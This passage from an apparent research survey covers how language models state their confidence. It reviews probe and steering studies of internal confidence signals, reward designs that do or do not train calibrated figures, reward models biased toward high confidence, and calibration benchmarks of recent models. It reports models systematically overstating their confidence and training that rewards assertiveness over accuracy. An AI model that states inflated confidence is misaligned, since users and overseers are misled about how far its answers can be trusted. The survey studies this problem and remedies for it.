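To find out what the stored signal contains, the team computed six measures from the log-probabilities of the answer's tokens: the mean, minimum, maximum and variance, and the values for the first and last tokens. Together, these measures explained 10% of the variance in the ratings. The activations at the line break explained a further 38%.

Token probabilities are a fair guide to accuracy. Their mean distinguished right from wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.75, slightly better than the 0.71 of the model's stated confidence ratings. However, the two signals have little in common. Kumaran and colleagues conclude that the model evaluates how well the answer fits the question, separately from the process that produced the answer.

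The comparison has two weaknesses. A probe on thousands of activations can pick up much more than a formula based on six measures, and its result depends on how researchers tune it. With another setting, the line-break activations explained about 75% of the variance. The six measures also describe only one wording of the answer, so the stored signal could partly reflect the total probability of all wordings.

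### Numeric scales and a reasoning model

The main experiments used verbal classes, but Gemma gave similar results when it wrote a number from 0 to 100, with a calibration error of 0.16 and an AUROC of 0.73. Kumaran and colleagues also found the stored signal in Gemma on mathematics problems and MMLU, and in Qwen2.5 7B on trivia.

They then tested Magistral Small, a reasoning model with 24 billion weights from the French company Mistral. It reasoned about each question before answering, and rated its confidence in a separate step. Patching and swapping at the line break after the answer again changed the ratings, but noising had no effect. Probes found that information about the rating built up over the reasoning and peaked at its last token, which suggests the model could still get the signal from there after noising. The test was also difficult because Magistral chose "Almost certain" about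 92% of the time.

Such signals may also influence the reasoning itself. *On the Interplay between Backtracking and Latent Confidence Directions in Reasoning Models* (2026) steered models at the last token of a sentence that proposed an answer. Steering was a more reliable way to control whether the model went back on that answer than changing how confident the written reasoning sounded.

### What the stored signal predicts

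If the model evaluates its answers separately, it should be able to reject an answer it has just given. In *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors*, Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues (2026) asked Gemma 3 27B to judge its own trivia answers. It confirmed 98% of the correct ones but also 68% of the wrong ones. Gemma's stated confidence predicted which wrong answers it would reject (AUROC 0.74), while token probabilities did no better than chance (0.48). A probe of the model's activations at the line break predicted the rejections much better (0.96). Kumaran and colleagues call stated confidence a "partial, lossy readout" of a richer internal signal.

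These figures measure how well each signal predicts the model's own verdict, which is often wrong. The line break predicted actual correctness less well. When Gemma replaced a wrong answer, the probe predicted whether the new answer was right with an AUROC of only 0.61, though measures such as stated confidence and token probability did no better than chance.

In *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (Kumaran, 2026), eight models answered questions and rated their confidence. Later, each model saw its answer again and chose whether to give it to a user or say "I don't know". On average, stated confidence predicted this choice better than it predicted whether the answer was correct, with an AUROC 0.16 higher. Token probabilities predicted both about equally well.

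Stated confidence could predict whether a model chooses to answer better than it predicts correctness, even if it were purely an estimate of correctness. For example, if a model withholds every answer it rates below 60%, the rating predicts perfectly which answers it will give but only roughly which are correct. Kumaran therefore took four models that answered multiple-choice questions without reasoning and removed the part of their stated confidence that token probabilities could account for. The remainder still predicted the choice, with a median AUROC of 0.64, but its AUROC for correctness was 0.49, where 0.5 is chance. In Gemma 4 31B, a probe on the activations just after the answer predicted the later choice with an AUROC of 0.94 and correctness with an AUROC of 0.66.

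Kumaran concludes that stated confidence mainly reflects how ready the model is to stand by its answer. The model does evaluate its answer before anyone asks how confident it is, and that evaluation affects what it does later. But if Kumaran is right, the part of the evaluation that goes beyond token probabilities may carry little information about whether the answer is true.

### Accuracy and stated confidence at right angles

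In *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, Miao and Ungar (2026) used linear probes to find two directions in the activations of Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 7B and Mistral 7B. One direction predicts how often the model solves a problem, measured over 50 attempts, and the other predicts the confidence it states. Other researchers used the same method for the size of numbers. In Qwen, the accuracy probe explained up to 55% of the variance on new questions, and the confidence probe explained up to 85%.

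The cosine between the two directions was below 0.04 at every layer, where 1 means the directions are the same and 0 means they are at right angles. With thousands of activations, two random directions have a cosine of about 0.02, so the probes' directions were hardly more alike than random ones. Miao and Ungar conclude that the model has the information it needs for a calibrated figure but doesn't use it when writing the figure.

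The signals for accuracy and confidence can be correlated even if their directions are at right angles. Height and weight are at right angles on a chart, but tall people still tend to be heavier. Miao and Ungar therefore ran further tests on groups of directions instead of single ones, and found that the two signals are only weakly related. The strongest correlation between the accuracy group and the confidence group was 0.40, and at most layers it was between 0.23 and 0.36. Removing the ten best directions for accuracy left the confidence probe with 96% to 99% of its explanatory power.

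The angle also depends on the method and the prompt. Miao and Ungar computed another pair of directions by subtracting average activations, much as Kumaran and colleagues did. When the prompt asked only for a confidence figure, the cosine reached +0.26. When it asked for both a figure and a solution, the cosine fell as low as −0.63, so the two directions were largely opposed. They call this "reasoning contamination" and suggest that solving the problem interferes with judging it. But their prompt asks for the figure first, and they took the activations at the end of the prompt. The model had not yet started its solution, so solving the problem can't have caused the effect, though the instruction to solve it may have.

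The team also built a steering pattern for stated confidence, using eleven versions of the prompt. One version told the model that it was "extremely uncertain" about its mathematical abilities, and another told it not to underestimate itself. The pattern may therefore capture an instruction about how confident to sound more than a judgement of the problem. On competition mathematics, strong steering downwards lowered Llama's average stated confidence from 45% to 18%, and strong steering upwards raised it to 86%. Patterns from base models also worked in the chat versions.

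Miao and Ungar then used the accuracy probe to choose a steering strength for each question, so that the model's stated confidence would match the probe's estimate. This greatly reduced the calibration error, as the table below shows. The result demonstrates that the activations contain useful information, but the model did not find it by itself. The researchers had trained the probe on measured success rates, and it produced a good estimate before they steered the model to state it.

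### Components that inflate the figure

In *Wired for Overconfidence*, Zhao, He and colleagues (2026) looked for the parts of a model that raise its stated confidence. They tested two small chat models, Qwen2.5 3B and Llama 3.2 3B, on two sets of trivia questions (PopQA and NQOpen) and on MMLU. Each model answered a question and then rated its confidence in the answer from 0 to 99.

For each wrong answer, the researchers made a second version of the conversation in which the model appeared to have given the correct answer. In each version, they measured how far the model favoured high figures over low ones by subtracting the average logit of figures such as 10 and 20 from that of figures such as 80 and 90. They selected the cases where the correct answer sharply lowered this difference, and estimated how much each connection inside the model contributed to it.

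Removing the 3,000 most important of the more than 500,000 connections in each model eliminated 74% to 79% of the preference for high figures. These connections mostly involved components in the middle and later layers, and the components were largely the same for all three sets of questions.

Zhao and colleagues conclude from a control experiment on Qwen that these components raise confidence in whatever the model itself said, whether it is true or not. They replaced the model's wrong answers with the correct answer, another wording of it, a plausible wrong answer or an unrelated phrase. When the model wrongly gave Henry Feilden's occupation as "architect", for example, the replacements included "politician" (correct), "priest" (plausible but wrong) and "board game" (unrelated). The preference for high figures fell by nearly the same amount for all four types of replacement, by 8.5, 8.2,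 7.7 and 8.7 points respectively.

A model whose confidence reflected how likely its answers were to be correct could show part of this pattern. If it gave a high probability to Feilden being an architect, it should be less confident in "politician". But its confidence should be much lower for "board game" than for "priest", and these components made no such distinction. The study also kept only cases in which the correct answer lowered confidence. In other cases the correct answer raised it, and the ten most important components were all different. So the study identifies a source of overconfidence, but it doesn't show that the whole model is insensitive to whether an answer is true.

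Zhao and colleagues then steered the ten most important components away from high confidence. The table gives the calibration error before and after steering in both studies. Zhao and colleagues tried several steering strengths on the same questions, and the table shows their best result.

| Study | Model | Questions | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Miao and Ungar | Llama 3.1 8B | Mathematics | 0.149 | 0.037 |
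| | Mistral 7B | Mathematics | 0.351 | 0.033 |
| | Qwen2.5 7B | Mathematics | 0.360 | 0.107 |
| Zhao and colleagues | Llama 3.2 3B | PopQA | 0.570 | 0.020 |
| | Llama 3.2 3B | NQOpen | 0.507 | 0.088 |
| | Llama 3.2 3B | MMLU | 0.171 | 0.074 |
| | Qwen2.5 3B | PopQA | 0.492 | 0.111 |
| | Qwen2.5 3B | NQOpen | 0.551 | 0.103 |
| | Qwen2.5 3B | MMLU | 0.281 | 0.188 |
| | Qwen2.5 7B | PopQA | 0.647 | 0.068 |
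| | Qwen2.5 7B | NQOpen | 0.626 | 0.109 |

On PopQA, Zhao and colleagues also tried replacing the activations of the ten components in Llama with a fixed average. This gave a calibration error of 0.018 and a Brier score of 0.161. Moderate steering gave a higher calibration error, 0.063, but a better Brier score, 0.146, so replacing the activations had evidently removed some of the information that separated right answers from wrong ones. A simple curve, fitted to labelled examples and used to adjust the figures after the model has written them, gave a lower calibration error than either intervention in all four comparisons. Zhao and colleagues present their method as evidence about the mechanism, not as the best way to correct the figures.

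### Whether the findings conflict

One group of researchers found that models evaluate their own answers, and two others found that the stated figures do not reflect whether the answers are correct. These findings are compatible, because a model can evaluate its answers and still translate the result badly into a percentage, like Model C in the first section. Components that push every figure upwards would have this effect, even if they acted on an accurate stored signal. The locations also fit this explanation, since Kumaran and colleagues trace the signal from the answer to the end of the prompt, and Zhao and colleagues study the components that act there, just before the model writes the figure.

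The translation into a stated confidence can vary widely, as Qwen2.5 7B shows. Its chat version had a calibration error of 0.06 when Kumaran and colleagues asked it to choose a verbal confidence class for answers from TriviaQA, and 0.647 when Zhao and colleagues asked it for a confidence figure from 0 to 99 on PopQA. The studies used different questions and different scales, so we can't tell which difference matters more. One possible explanation is that the model's figures stay high when the questions become harder.

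A bad translation of this kind can't be the whole explanation, though, because it would leave the AUROC unchanged. In Kumaran's study of commitment, token probabilities separated right answers from wrong ones better than stated confidence did in the four models without reasoning. The AUROCs were 0.62 to 0.80 for token probabilities and 0.51 to 0.68 for stated confidence. Some of the information about accuracy in the token probabilities is therefore missing from the stated confidence, which is consistent with the weak link Miao and Ungar found between the two signals.

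Miao and Ungar also measured something different from Kumaran and colleagues, who asked for a rating of an answer already in the prompt. Miao and Ungar asked the model how likely it was to solve a problem and told it not to solve it. The model had no answer to evaluate, so their results neither confirm nor refute the claim that models store an evaluation of each answer.

The remaining disagreement is about how much the model's evaluation of its answer depends on whether the answer is correct. Gemma's ratings have an AUROC of 0.71, which shows that they depend on correctness to some extent. That dependence may come from the same knowledge that token probabilities reflect, and the rest of the signal may express commitment to the answer. Kumaran's later results suggest this, but they come from multiple-choice questions, while the first study used free-answer questions.

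### What remains unknown about frontier models

These studies examined activations only in models with up to 31 billion weights. Outside researchers can't examine the activations of closed frontier models, so they can only compare behaviour. Kumaran's eight models included GPT-4o, a preview of Gemini 3 Flash and Moonshot's large open model Kimi K2. In the four reasoning models, stated confidence predicted the later choice better than it predicted correctness in 15 of 16 combinations of model and question set. This makes it plausible that larger models work similarly, but different mechanisms could produce the same behaviour.

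The main difference between the experiments on stored confidence and ordinary use of a frontier model is how much the model can reason before giving a figure. In the experiments, even Magistral, a reasoning model, had to give its rating without further reasoning. A frontier model may use many hidden tokens to reason about how sure it should be, and could base its figure on that reasoning instead of a signal stored after the answer. Kumaran and colleagues also didn't test instructions to sound confident or cautious. Such instructions might change how the model evaluates its answer, or only how it turns that evaluation into a figure.

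Developers may also have trained frontier models to state their confidence accurately, which could strengthen the link between the internal signals and the stated figure. None of these studies covers forecasts. When a model gives a 70% chance of rain tomorrow, the percentage is itself the answer, so the model has no earlier answer to evaluate.

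## How post-training changes stated confidence

Next-token training compares a stated percentage with the one a person wrote. Post-training can compare it with whether the model's answer was right. This can teach the model to state percentages that match its own accuracy, which text prediction could not do, but the result depends on how the reward scores the percentage. Developers mostly reward correct answers or replies that people prefer, and neither reward trains a model to say "70%" for answers that are right 70% of the time.

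### What each reward does to the figure

Let p be the chance that an answer is right and q the confidence the model states. In these letters, the expected Brier penalty from the first section is

(q − p)² + p(1 − p),

which is lowest at q = p. If an answer has a 60% chance of being right, stating 60% costs 0.24 on average and stating 90% costs 0.33. Developers don't need to know p to train with this penalty. They only need to know whether each answer was right, because the average over many answers favours the true chance.

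Reasoning models usually train on a simpler reward, 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The expected reward is p, regardless of q, so a model that states 99% after every answer gets the same expected reward as an equally accurate model that is calibrated. In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) point out that this reward also treats a lucky guess like a well-founded answer, and an admission of ignorance like an error. They used it to train the base model Qwen2.5 7B on HotpotQA, a set of questions whose answers combine facts from several paragraphs. Afterwards, 63% of the model's answers were right, and its calibration error (0.37), Brier score (0.37) and AUROC (0.50) were the same as if it had stated 100% every time.

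Preference training often uses a reward model, a network that learns from people's choices between pairs of replies and then scores new ones. Suppose its score rises by bq when a reply states confidence q, whether or not the answer is right. If b is positive, stating 100% always earns the highest score. Subtracting a Brier penalty, the squared difference between q and the outcome (1 if right, 0 if wrong), would reduce this overconfidence but not remove it. If the answer has probability p of being right, the expected score is bq − (q − p)² plus terms that don't depend on q. It is highest at q = p + b/2, so with b = 0.2 the highest-scoring confidence would be 10 points too high for any p up to 90%.

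### Reward models that prefer high confidence

Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, found that existing reward models prefer replies with high stated confidence. They took pairs of replies in which one was better, and added a random confidence score from 0 to 10 to each reply. When the reward models compared two copies of the same reply, they consistently preferred the copy with a high score (7 to 10) to the one with a low score (0 to 3), even when both copies were of the worse reply. When the worse reply had a high score and the better reply a low one, the reward models chose the worse reply much more often than without scores.

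The team also compared two preference-trained models with their earlier versions on CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge. The earlier versions gave a wide range of confidence scores, while the later ones mostly gave the highest. A positive b would produce this change, though the comparison doesn't prove that biased rewards caused it. Preference data seldom includes confidence scores, so the reward models may have learned the bias from people's preference for assertive replies.

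Leng and colleagues propose two remedies. The first retrains the reward model to reward high confidence scores on better replies and low ones on worse replies. With Llama 3 8B on GSM8K, this lowered the calibration error by 6.4 percentage points compared with ordinary preference training. The second keeps the reward model unchanged and adds a bonus of 2(r − m)(s − 0.5), where r is the reward for the reply without its confidence score, m is a running average of past rewards, and s is the confidence score on a scale from 0 to 1.

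This bonus is linear in s, so the value of s that maximizes it is always 0 or 1, never something like 0.7, and the bonus is therefore not a proper scoring rule. Both remedies also rely on preferences instead of an answer key. *Rewarding Doubt* (Bani-Harouni, Pellegrini and colleagues, 2025) tested them on TriviaQA and found calibration errors of 0.33 and 0.36, about the same as the 0.35 of an ordinary chat version of Llama 3 8B.

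### Stated confidence in early chat models

Preference training can inflate stated confidence and still leave it better calibrated than other measures of a model's confidence. In *Just Ask for Calibration*, Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023) tested five chat models on TriviaQA, TruthfulQA and SciQ, a set of science exam questions. They compared stated confidence with what they call the models' conditional probabilities. Many of the models didn't give users token probabilities, so the team estimated the conditional probabilities from how often each answer appeared in ten replies to the same question. The table gives the calibration errors.

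| Model | TriviaQA, sampled | TriviaQA, stated | SciQ, sampled | SciQ, stated | TruthfulQA, sampled | TruthfulQA, stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) | 0.140 | 0.068 | 0.256 | 0.234 | 0.451 | 0.389 |
| GPT-4 | 0.078 | 0.024 | 0.219 | 0.201 | 0.445 | 0.350 |
| Claude 1 | 0.074 | 0.049 | 0.216 | 0.265 | 0.432 | 0.440 |
| Claude 2 | 0.089 | 0.072 | 0.181 | 0.204 | 0.409 | 0.345 |
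| Llama 2 70B Chat | 0.151 | 0.071 | 0.266 | 0.196 | 0.405 | 0.386 |

Stated confidence had the lower error in 12 of the 15 comparisons. Asking for four guesses, each with a probability, often helped more. On SciQ, it cut the error of ChatGPT's stated confidence from 0.234 to 0.065 and GPT-4's from 0.201 to 0.056. Tian and colleagues took the idea from psychology, where people become less overconfident after considering other answers. Having the model reason step by step before answering did not improve the figures.

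Part of stated confidence's advantage over sampled frequency arises because preference training makes sampled frequencies too high. The training concentrates probability on the most likely answer, so the model repeats that answer more often. The better measure for ranking answers varied by model and dataset. On TriviaQA, for GPT-4, Claude 1 and Llama 2, leaving out the least confident answers raised accuracy more with sampled frequency than with stated confidence. The reverse was true for ChatGPT and Claude 2. On TruthfulQA, stated confidence ranked answers better for every model except Claude 1.

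These results don't contradict those of Leng and colleagues, who compared stated confidence before and after preference training, because Tian and colleagues compared two measures in models that had already been through it. Tian and colleagues also didn't train any model to state its confidence, so their results don't show where the information in the figures came from.

### Labels from measured success rates

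A year earlier, Lin and colleagues had trained GPT-3 directly to state its confidence. They labeled each answer with GPT-3's success rate on that type of arithmetic problem. A type was defined by its operation, number of digits and number format. They note that even "10 × 10 = 100" could get a low label, because GPT-3 fails at most multiplications of two-digit numbers. Since right and wrong answers within a type get the same label, this training teaches the model the average difficulty of each type.

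The experiment tested whether GPT-3 could estimate the difficulty of unfamiliar kinds of problem. Its median accuracy was 21% on the training tasks and 65% on the tasks with several correct answers, so its stated confidence needed to rise considerably. Its confidence rose but remained too low, though its estimates were still clearly better than a fixed guess. It seemed to write only percentages that had appeared as training labels.

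Lin and colleagues tested whether surface features could explain this by fitting a simple statistical model to the number of digits, the operation and the number format. On multiplication and division, GPT-3's Brier score was 0.127 and the simple model's was 0.177. On the problems with several correct answers, the scores were almost equal, at 0.290 and 0.297, although GPT-3 had the lower calibration error. Much of what GPT-3 carried over to those problems may therefore have been an association between surface features and difficulty.

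In another version, the labels were words instead of percentages. The names "john", "sam", "matt", "dan" and "tom" worked very slightly better than the words from "lowest" to "highest". GPT-3 can't have learned from people's writing that "sam" stands for a level of confidence, so it must have learned this from the labels.

### Scoring rules in the objective

Lin and colleagues regarded reinforcement learning with a proper scoring rule as the more principled method, but supervised training was easier with OpenAI's tools. Damani and colleagues use such a reward. A right answer earns 1 − (1 − q)² and a wrong one −q². If the model states q = p, the expected reward is

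p − p(1 − p) = p².

The expected reward rises with p, the chance that the answer is correct, so the model does best by giving the answer most likely to be right and stating its true chance. The reward for correctness is needed because, with the Brier penalty alone, a model could avoid any loss by giving an answer that is certain to be wrong and stating 0%.

Log loss doesn't work when combined with a reward for correctness in the same way. For an answer with an even chance of being right, the expected reward would be 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19, while a deliberately wrong answer with 0% confidence would earn 0. Damani and colleagues show that the combined reward favours correct answers only if the scoring rule's penalty is bounded.

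Bani-Harouni and colleagues can use a logarithmic reward because they train only the stated confidence. The model writes its answer first, then states its confidence q, expressed here as a probability. The reward is ln q if the answer is right and ln(1 − q) if it is wrong. If the answer has probability p of being right, the expected reward has slope p/q − (1 − p)/(1 − q), which is zero at q = p, where the expected reward is highest. The model states its confidence as a whole number from 0 to 10, and a cap near the extremes prevents an infinite penalty.

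*ConfTuner* uses no reinforcement learning. Its loss is

Σ πᵢ (y − i/N)²,

where πᵢ is the probability the model gives to writing the figure i on a scale from 0 to N, and y is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The loss is the average Brier penalty over all the figures the model might write. It is lowest when all the probability is on the figure closest to the true chance, whereas log loss on human text spreads probability over whatever figures people use.

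The training data also differ. Damani and colleagues trained one model on 20,000 HotpotQA questions, after removing one or both of the relevant paragraphs from two thirds of them. Bani-Harouni and colleagues trained on TriviaQA, and *ConfTuner* needed only 2,000 HotpotQA examples. The table compares each model before and after training, listing results on familiar questions first. MedQA contains medical exam questions.

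| Objective | Model | Test questions | Calibration error before | After | AUROC before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness and Brier reward | Qwen2.5 7B | HotpotQA | 0.53 | 0.03 | 0.54 | 0.69 |
| | | Six other sets | 0.40 | 0.21 | 0.54 | 0.68 |
| Logarithmic reward | Llama 3 8B | TriviaQA | 0.35 | 0.02 | 0.59 | 0.86 |
| | | MedQA | 0.45 | 0.11 | 0.51 | 0.66 |
| | | CommonsenseQA | 0.28 | 0.29 | 0.54 | 0.64 |
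| Average Brier penalty | Llama 3.1 8B | HotpotQA | 0.48 | 0.04 | 0.69 | 0.74 |
| | | Four other sets | 0.23 | 0.13 | 0.57 | 0.66 |
| | Qwen2.5 7B | HotpotQA | 0.63 | 0.42 | 0.69 | 0.72 |
| | | Four other sets | 0.31 | 0.25 | 0.60 | 0.68 |
| | Ministral 8B | HotpotQA | 0.68 | 0.10 | 0.52 | 0.79 |
| | | Four other sets | 0.38 | 0.21 | 0.52 | 0.65 |

On familiar questions, the calibration error nearly disappeared in three of the five cases. On unfamiliar questions, it usually fell but remained large, and on CommonsenseQA it didn't fall. The AUROC rose in every case, so the training did more than lower inflated confidence estimates.

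Training with the Brier reward gave slightly lower accuracy than training for correctness alone (62.1% versus 63.0% on HotpotQA). Damani and colleagues also tested how much of the improvement in calibration came from the reasoning about uncertainty that their model writes before stating its confidence. Prompting the correctness-only model to reason this way reduced its calibration error only from 0.37 to 0.34. The Brier-trained model had an error of 0.09 even without that reasoning. However, when the Brier-trained model gave conflicting answers to the same unfamiliar question, its confidence in them still added up to more than 100%.

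### Figures that the model seldom writes

Reinforcement learning can reward only the confidence figures that a model writes. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, published in September 2026, examines what happens when a model almost never states low confidence. When Qwen3 8B and two other small reasoning models answered mathematics problems, fewer than 5% of the sampled replies stated a confidence below 50%, and even wrong answers mostly came with one of a few high figures.

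The paper calls this starting distribution the confidence prior and shows that it persists because training is slow to raise the probability of figures the model rarely writes. Training changes the logit of figure i in proportion to πᵢ(uᵢ − J), where πᵢ is the probability that the model writes the figure, uᵢ is the expected reward for writing it, and J is the average reward. Suppose an answer has a 30% chance of being right, and the model writes "95" with probability 0.99 and "30" with probability 0.01. The value of this expression for "30" is then 0.004. If the model wrote each figure half the time, it would be 0.106, about 25 times as large. The same formula describes the slope of the loss in *ConfTuner*, which may be why the calibration error of Qwen2.5 7B stayed at 0.42 even on HotpotQA.

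When the researchers trained Qwen3 8B with the reward of Damani and colleagues, its calibration error fell, but its AUROC did not rise and the model still used few distinct confidence figures. Its accuracy was 39.1% lower on MinervaMath than on the easier Math500, but its average confidence was only 9.7% lower. The paper's own test results were better, with average AUROC over eight mathematics benchmarks rising from 0.72 before this training to 0.82 after it.

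The proposed remedy, CalibSFT, trains the model on a wide range of confidence levels before reinforcement learning starts. The researchers sample 50 replies to each question. Each reply's target confidence is halfway between the share of replies that are right and its own score, which is 1 if right and 0 if wrong. If 40% of the replies are right, the target is 70% for a right reply and 20% for a wrong one. These targets average 0.4 × 70% + 0.6 × 20% = 40%, the measured success rate. The researchers then select examples so that all targets are equally common. The model learns confidence from both right and wrong replies, but reasoning only from right ones.

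This preparation lowered the calibration error after reinforcement learning from 0.14 to 0.09 on mathematics and from 0.31 to 0.18 on eight other question sets. The AUROC improved less, from 0.82 to 0.86 on mathematics and from 0.69 to 0.71 on the other sets. CalibSFT alone lowered the AUROC on the other sets from 0.66 to 0.61, so examples without reinforcement learning did not teach a general ability to recognise errors.

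A shortage of low-confidence training targets had already spoiled a smaller experiment, reported in April 2026 in *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence*. Gemma 3 4B answered each of 2,000 trivia questions ten times, and the target confidence for each question ranged from 5% if no answers were right to 95% if all ten were. The preregistered plan included a stopping rule and kept only the questions whose most common answer was right, to avoid training the model on false answers. This removed 893 questions, including nearly all those with low targets.

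The model learned to write 95% almost every time. Its AUROC fell from 0.55 to 0.51, its accuracy dropped by 7.6 percentage points, and the rule required the author to stop. In a further experiment outside the plan, the author trained on all 2,000 questions, and the AUROC on new trivia questions rose to 0.77. In a control with the targets shuffled among the questions, the AUROC was 0.50, so the improvement didn't come merely from practising the format.

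This helped only partly. Almost every stated confidence was now 5% or 95%, because the model had answered 85% of the training questions either always right or always wrong. It was right on 77% of the answers it gave 95% confidence and 22% of those it gave 5%, so the figures worked more as labels for "probably right" and "probably wrong" than as probabilities. Accuracy on trivia again fell by about 7.5 points. On MMLU, which was not part of the training, the AUROC rose from 0.54 to 0.62.

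### Each question or the average difficulty

A model can bring its calibration error to zero by always stating its average accuracy, as Model B does in the first section. If 62% of its answers are right, always stating 62% gives a Brier score of 0.62 × 0.38 = 0.24. The table uses the score from this constant confidence as a baseline for the models trained with the reward of Damani and colleagues. The results for Qwen3 8B come from the confidence-priors study.

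| Model and training questions | Test questions | Brier score, trained figure | Brier score, constant figure | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B, HotpotQA | HotpotQA | 0.21 | 0.24 | 0.69 |
| | Six other sets | 0.21 | 0.25 | 0.68 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, mathematics | Mathematics | 0.17 | 0.20 | 0.67 |
| | Five other sets | 0.28 | 0.25 | 0.60 |
| Qwen3 8B, mathematics | Mathematics | 0.14 | 0.23 | 0.82 |
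| | Eight other sets | 0.31 | 0.25 | 0.69 |
| Qwen3 8B with CalibSFT, mathematics | Mathematics | 0.13 | 0.22 | 0.86 |
| | Eight other sets | 0.23 | 0.25 | 0.71 |

On HotpotQA, the correctness-only model had a Brier score of 0.37. Stating the same confidence for every answer would account for most of the improvement to 0.21, so the reward mainly corrected the average stated confidence. Outside mathematics, two of the three models trained on mathematics did worse than a constant figure because their stated confidence was too high for the new questions, although their AUROCs show that it still separated some right answers from wrong ones.

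The constant baseline makes Qwen3 8B's mathematics results look somewhat better than they are, because the eight benchmarks range from grade-school to competition problems, and recognising the benchmark would help the model beat that baseline. The AUROC is safer evidence, since the researchers computed it for each benchmark separately before averaging. The values of 0.82 for mathematics and 0.86 for trivia can't come from the average difficulty of either subject as a whole, so on familiar material the model's stated confidence after training does depend on the individual question.

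Stated confidence may still reflect how hard the question is rather than whether the particular answer is right. *ConfTuner* hints at this with an experiment in which a trained Llama 3.1 8B rated the answers of GPT-4o, a much stronger model. On the four unfamiliar datasets, Llama's ratings had an average AUROC of 0.60, compared with 0.57 for GPT-4o's own confidence figures. Llama had no access to GPT-4o's activations, so it must have judged from the text of the question and answer.

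In the Gemma experiment, confidence also didn't reliably rank answers within groups of questions of similar difficulty, though few questions fell between the extremes of difficulty. A stronger test would compare the model's confidence in right and wrong answers to the same question. CalibSFT sets different confidence targets for such answers, but its reported AUROCs mix answers to different questions, so we can't tell from them whether the model is judging its answer or the difficulty of the question.

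## Whether stated probabilities behave like probabilities

The experiments on training stated confidence mostly used small open models. Outside researchers can't look inside the frontier models that most people use, but they can compare these models' estimates with the truth, with each other, and with the answers the models give when asked the same question again.

### Calibration on questions with known answers

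*Confidence Bench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 recent models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on 200 four-option multiple-choice questions. The first author wrote the questions by hand and keeps them private, so that no model can have trained on them. A quarter are spatial puzzles, a quarter are calculations in which one rounding error gives a wrong answer, and a quarter ask for a particular word in a well-known book. The rest ask about things that only someone who was there could know, such as the colour of a certain kiosk in Madrid on 1 April 2026. Each model answered every question three times at temperature 1 and gave a whole number from 0 to 100 as the probability that its answer was right.

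The baseline is the expected Brier score of someone who guesses at random and always says 25%, which is 0.25 × 0.75² + 0.75 × 0.25² = 0.1875. For a second comparison, the last column of the table gives the score a model would have had if it had stated its overall accuracy every time.

| Model | Accuracy (%) | Calibration error | Brier score | Brier score of a constant figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
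| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0 | 0.069 | 0.103 | 0.182 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 82.7 | 0.086 | 0.103 | 0.143 |
| One human tester | 70.5 | 0.053 | 0.105 | 0.208 |
| GPT-5, standard reasoning | 76.6 | 0.067 | 0.117 | 0.179 |
| GPT-5, high reasoning | 75.8 | 0.076 | 0.121 | 0.183 |
| GPT-5 Mini | 72.1 | 0.091 | 0.131 | 0.201 |
| GPT-5 Nano | 70.5 | 0.083 | 0.133 | 0.208 |
| GPT-5, low reasoning | 74.9 | 0.078 | 0.141 | 0.188 |
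| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 69.0 | 0.096 | 0.145 | 0.214 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 74.5 | 0.141 | 0.149 | 0.190 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 70.8 | 0.110 | 0.183 | 0.207 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 67.3 | 0.124 | 0.191 | 0.220 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 69.4 | 0.198 | 0.213 | 0.212 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 60.6 | 0.188 | 0.227 | 0.239 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 57.8 | 0.169 | 0.251 | 0.244 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 55.3 | 0.344 | 0.367 | 0.247 |

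Gemini 3.1 Pro gave the most correct answers, but ffrench-Constant and colleagues rank Claude Opus 4.6 first for calibration, based on unrounded Brier scores. The two models are effectively tied on calibration, because Gemini's score had a standard deviation of 0.012 between runs. Accuracy and calibration differ more clearly among lower-ranked models. Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 Nano had similar accuracy, but their Brier scores were 0.213 and 0.133.

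Five models scored worse than the random guesser's 0.1875. This can happen even to a model that is right more often than the guesser, because an honest forecaster's expected score, q(1 − q), is highest when q, the chance of being right, is 50%. A model that is right half the time and states 50% every time scores 0.25. A fairer comparison is with stating the same probability for every answer. Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash did slightly better than that, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 gained nothing from varying their figures, and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite did much worse. Nearly all of Flash-Lite's figures were either close to 25% or above 80%, and they had little to do with whether its answers were right.

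Even the good scores may come largely from recognising the kind of question. Most models got nearly all the calculations right and had to guess at the unknowable questions, so they could beat a constant estimate just by giving high figures to the first group and low figures to the second. Many models wrote 25% on the unknowable questions, although they were right considerably more often. The prompt had told them that 25 means guessing at random among four options, and the paper concedes that stated probabilities may partly reflect the prompt.

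The human tester, a volunteer with internet access and one minute per question, did about as well as the best models. But one person is a weak benchmark, and the paper reports an overall accuracy of 70.5% for the tester, even though the tester's accuracies in the four equal-sized categories average 66%.

Within each generation, the larger Claude and Gemini models had better Brier scores than the smaller ones. GPT-5 also did better with standard or high reasoning effort than with low. The newest models weren't always the best calibrated, as Flash-Lite shows.

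### When the questions get much harder

Humanity's Last Exam (HLE) is a set of 2,500 expert-written questions from many academic subjects. Scale AI, a data company, built it with the nonprofit Center for AI Safety. Scale AI uses each model's stated confidence to compute a root-mean-square calibration error. The calculation squares the gap between confidence and accuracy in each group of answers, averages the squares and takes the root, so large gaps count for more than in the ordinary calibration error. The table shows results from the encyclopedia article *Humanity's Last Exam* as of March 2026.

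| Model | Accuracy (%) | Calibration error (points) | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 45.9 | 50 | 96 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 34.4 | 46 | 80 |
| GPT-5 Pro | 31.6 | 49 | 81 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 24.4 | 67 | 91 |
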